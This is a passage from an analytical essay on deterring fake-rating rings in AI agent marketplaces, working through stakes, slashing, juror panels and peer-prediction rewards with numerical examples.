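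As an alternative, they study shrinking the total reward as the number of accounts grows. If accounts are free, a participant never gains by adding one as long as each extra account cuts the reward per account by at least half. But ten honest participants would then together receive only about 2% of what a single participant would have received.

### Who puts up the stake

A stake avoids some of the waste of an entry fee because honest participants get it back. But a stake requires a central authority to decide who has misbehaved, as Friedman and Resnick note, and a fee doesn't. The money could come from the rated agent, the rater or a validator.

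| Who deposits | Possible reason for slashing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rated agent | Proof that it bought or staged ratings | A rival can plant false praise to frame it |
| Rater | Proof that a rating was false | One deposit may cover many ratings |
| Validator | A repeat of the task gives another result | Staged work may be correct |

Requiring a stake from the rated agent, B, puts the penalty on the party with the most to gain from false praise. But if the marketplace slashes the stake whenever it finds false praise in B's record, a rival could open some accounts and file fifty top ratings of B. At the median cost on Base, the rival would spend about 14 cents and could destroy a stake of $2,425. The marketplace would therefore need proof that B arranged the ratings, which is harder to get than proof that they are false.

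Stakes from raters make framing more expensive because the rival risks money too. They also divide the burden among raters. If B needs fifty different raters and the marketplace slashes all of them together, each has to deposit only $48.50, which costs an honest rater about $2.40 a year. These amounts are enough only if the marketplace limits how many ratings one deposit can support. Xiong and colleagues found a reviewer on Base who had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

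Slashing is simplest when a computer can check the proof. If a computer that helps maintain the Ethereum blockchain signs two conflicting blocks, the two signatures prove the offence, and Ethereum takes part of that computer's deposit. AgentChain's dispute system similarly checks agents' work by recomputing the disputed step, then takes the loser's deposit.

ERC-8004 also allows for validators who put up a stake and repeat an agent's work. But as of May 2026, the three chains that Xiong and colleagues studied had no working validation registry, so no validator there could have lost a stake through one. For the rating system, they suggest a stake that the marketplace slashes after a successful dispute, but they leave building and testing such a system to future work.

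None of these automatic proofs would catch A and B if B really sorts A's list. To slash their stake, somebody still has to find good evidence that A and B share an owner or agreed on the rating in advance, although the stake does make that evidence more valuable.

Some signs of a false entry, such as two ratings that cite the same payment, could trigger slashing automatically, but a ring that knows the rule can make a second payment to avoid this. A shared first funder is too weak a sign to justify taking anyone's money.

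### When the judge is wrong or dishonest

Suppose the marketplace catches 20% of rings each year but also slashes 5% of honest participants. An honest newcomer with a $2,425 stake then has a 5% chance each year of losing all of it. This adds an average loss of $121 a year, as much as the interest.

To deter the ring, the expected penalty d × S must be at least $485. If the marketplace wrongly slashes honest participants with probability w, they each lose w × S on average, which is at least w ÷ d × $485. Changing the size of the stake can't lower this minimum. Only better evidence can, by lowering w or raising d. If the marketplace wrongly slashed 0.5% of honest participants instead of 5%, the minimum would fall to about $12.

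A marketplace can discourage careless accusations by requiring the accuser to deposit money too. It might also offer the accuser part of the slashed stake as a reward, to encourage investigation. But if B learns that an investigator is about to expose the fraud, a confederate can file the accusation first and claim the reward for the ring. If the reward is half the stake, the ring loses only $1,212 of its $2,425 stake. The marketplace would have to either double the stake or both delay the reward and divide it.

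A for-profit marketplace can choose whether to police fake reviews and publish ratings faithfully, and its own interests can conflict with doing so. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) studies this conflict with a model of trust between trading partners. A platform that earns fees from staged deals has a reason to overlook them. If it also keeps slashed stakes, it has a reason to convict innocent people. Giving the stakes to charity would remove only the second incentive.

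Drawing a panel of jurors at random avoids reliance on one company. If five jurors decide by majority, a ring that controls 10% of the pool gets at least three seats about 1% of the time. This rises to 16% if the ring controls 30% of the pool, and to 50% if it controls half. The limits on invented accounts must therefore also apply to jurors.

The ring could also bribe jurors it doesn't control. To save a stake of $2,425, it would pay three jurors up to about $808 each. Larger stakes make larger bribes worthwhile, so a marketplace that raises the stake for a valuable job may also need a larger or better-protected panel. Jurors could put up stakes too, but someone would then have to decide when a juror should lose one.

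### One stake behind many promises

A stake that deters one fraud may be too small when its owner can commit several at once. Suppose B uses the same $2,425 to support ten separate frauds, on different marketplaces or against different customers. Each brings in $500 and costs $15 in fees, so B makes $4,850 in total. If each fraud independently has a 20% chance of exposing B, the chance that at least one does is 89%. B's expected loss is then about $2,165, which still leaves a profit of almost $2,700.

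The marketplace can prevent this by reserving part of the stake for each promise, much as AgentValve reserves trust for each payment. But an honest agent with ten jobs in progress would then need a stake of $24,250, which would cost about $1,210 a year. Marketplaces that accept the same deposit would have to share a record of what is already reserved.

Large deposits favour participants who can borrow cheaply. A firm that can borrow at 5% pays $121 a year in interest on a $2,425 stake, while a newcomer who borrows at 20% pays $485, even though the newcomer may be the better translator. If the marketplace also treats larger stakes as a sign of confidence and ranks agents by them, the richer firm can raise its rank by staking more and recover the money when it leaves.

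A large stake shows confidence in good conduct only if the owner would probably lose it for committing fraud. If nobody can detect the ring, B can deposit $2,425, cheat for two months and withdraw the deposit, losing about $20 in interest.

### Paying raters to agree

Another approach is to reward honest ratings. Peer prediction pays a rater according to how the rating compares with those of other customers, so the marketplace doesn't need to know which ratings are true. This is possible because one customer's experience helps predict what others will report.

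Suppose half of all translators satisfy nine customers in ten and the other half satisfy three in ten. The marketplace pays a rater $1 if the rating matches that of another customer of the same translator. A dissatisfied customer can infer that the translator is probably one of the poorer ones, so there is a 62.5% chance that the other customer was dissatisfied too. If the other customer reports honestly, reporting "bad" earns the dissatisfied customer 62.5 cents on average, compared with 37.5 cents for reporting "good". A satisfied customer has a 75% chance of a match by reporting "good", so both kinds of customer earn more on average by reporting honestly.

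Honest reporting pays less than collusion, however. Honest raters match 70% of the time and earn 70 cents on average, while raters who agree to always report "good" earn the full dollar. The honest minority may then do the same, because a dissatisfied customer earns more by reporting "good" if more than 20% of the other ratings come from people who always report "good".

Members of a ring have a further reason to lie, because each false entry is worth $10 to them. Even if the other customer were honest, a dissatisfied customer in the ring would gain only 25 cents per dollar of reward by telling the truth. The reward would have to exceed $40 per matching rating to offset the lost $10. At that level, honest raters would earn an average of $28 each for rating a $10 job.

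The marketplace can make simple collusion less attractive by paying more for agreement on "bad", say $2.50, than for agreement on "good", say $1. Honest raters then earn about $1.08 on average, slightly more than the $1 earned by raters who collude to always report "good". After either a good or a bad experience, an honest report still earns more on average than a false one, provided the other customer is honest. But colluders can now earn $2.50 each by always reporting "bad". A ring that wants to promote B may also accept 8 cents less per rating to get an entry worth $10.

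These payments are useful when real customers are careless or have small reasons to lie. They fail when a ring supplies both a rating and the rating the marketplace compares it with. The ring's customers are confederates with no honest experience to report, and the ring collects the reward for every staged deal on top of the better reputation. Drawing the comparison rating at random from the whole marketplace doesn't solve the problem, because only B's customers can judge B's work, and the ring may have supplied most of them.

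The same difficulty affects jurors when a marketplace pays them for voting with the majority. If they expect the others to acquit, they earn more by acquitting too, even when the evidence against A and B is good.
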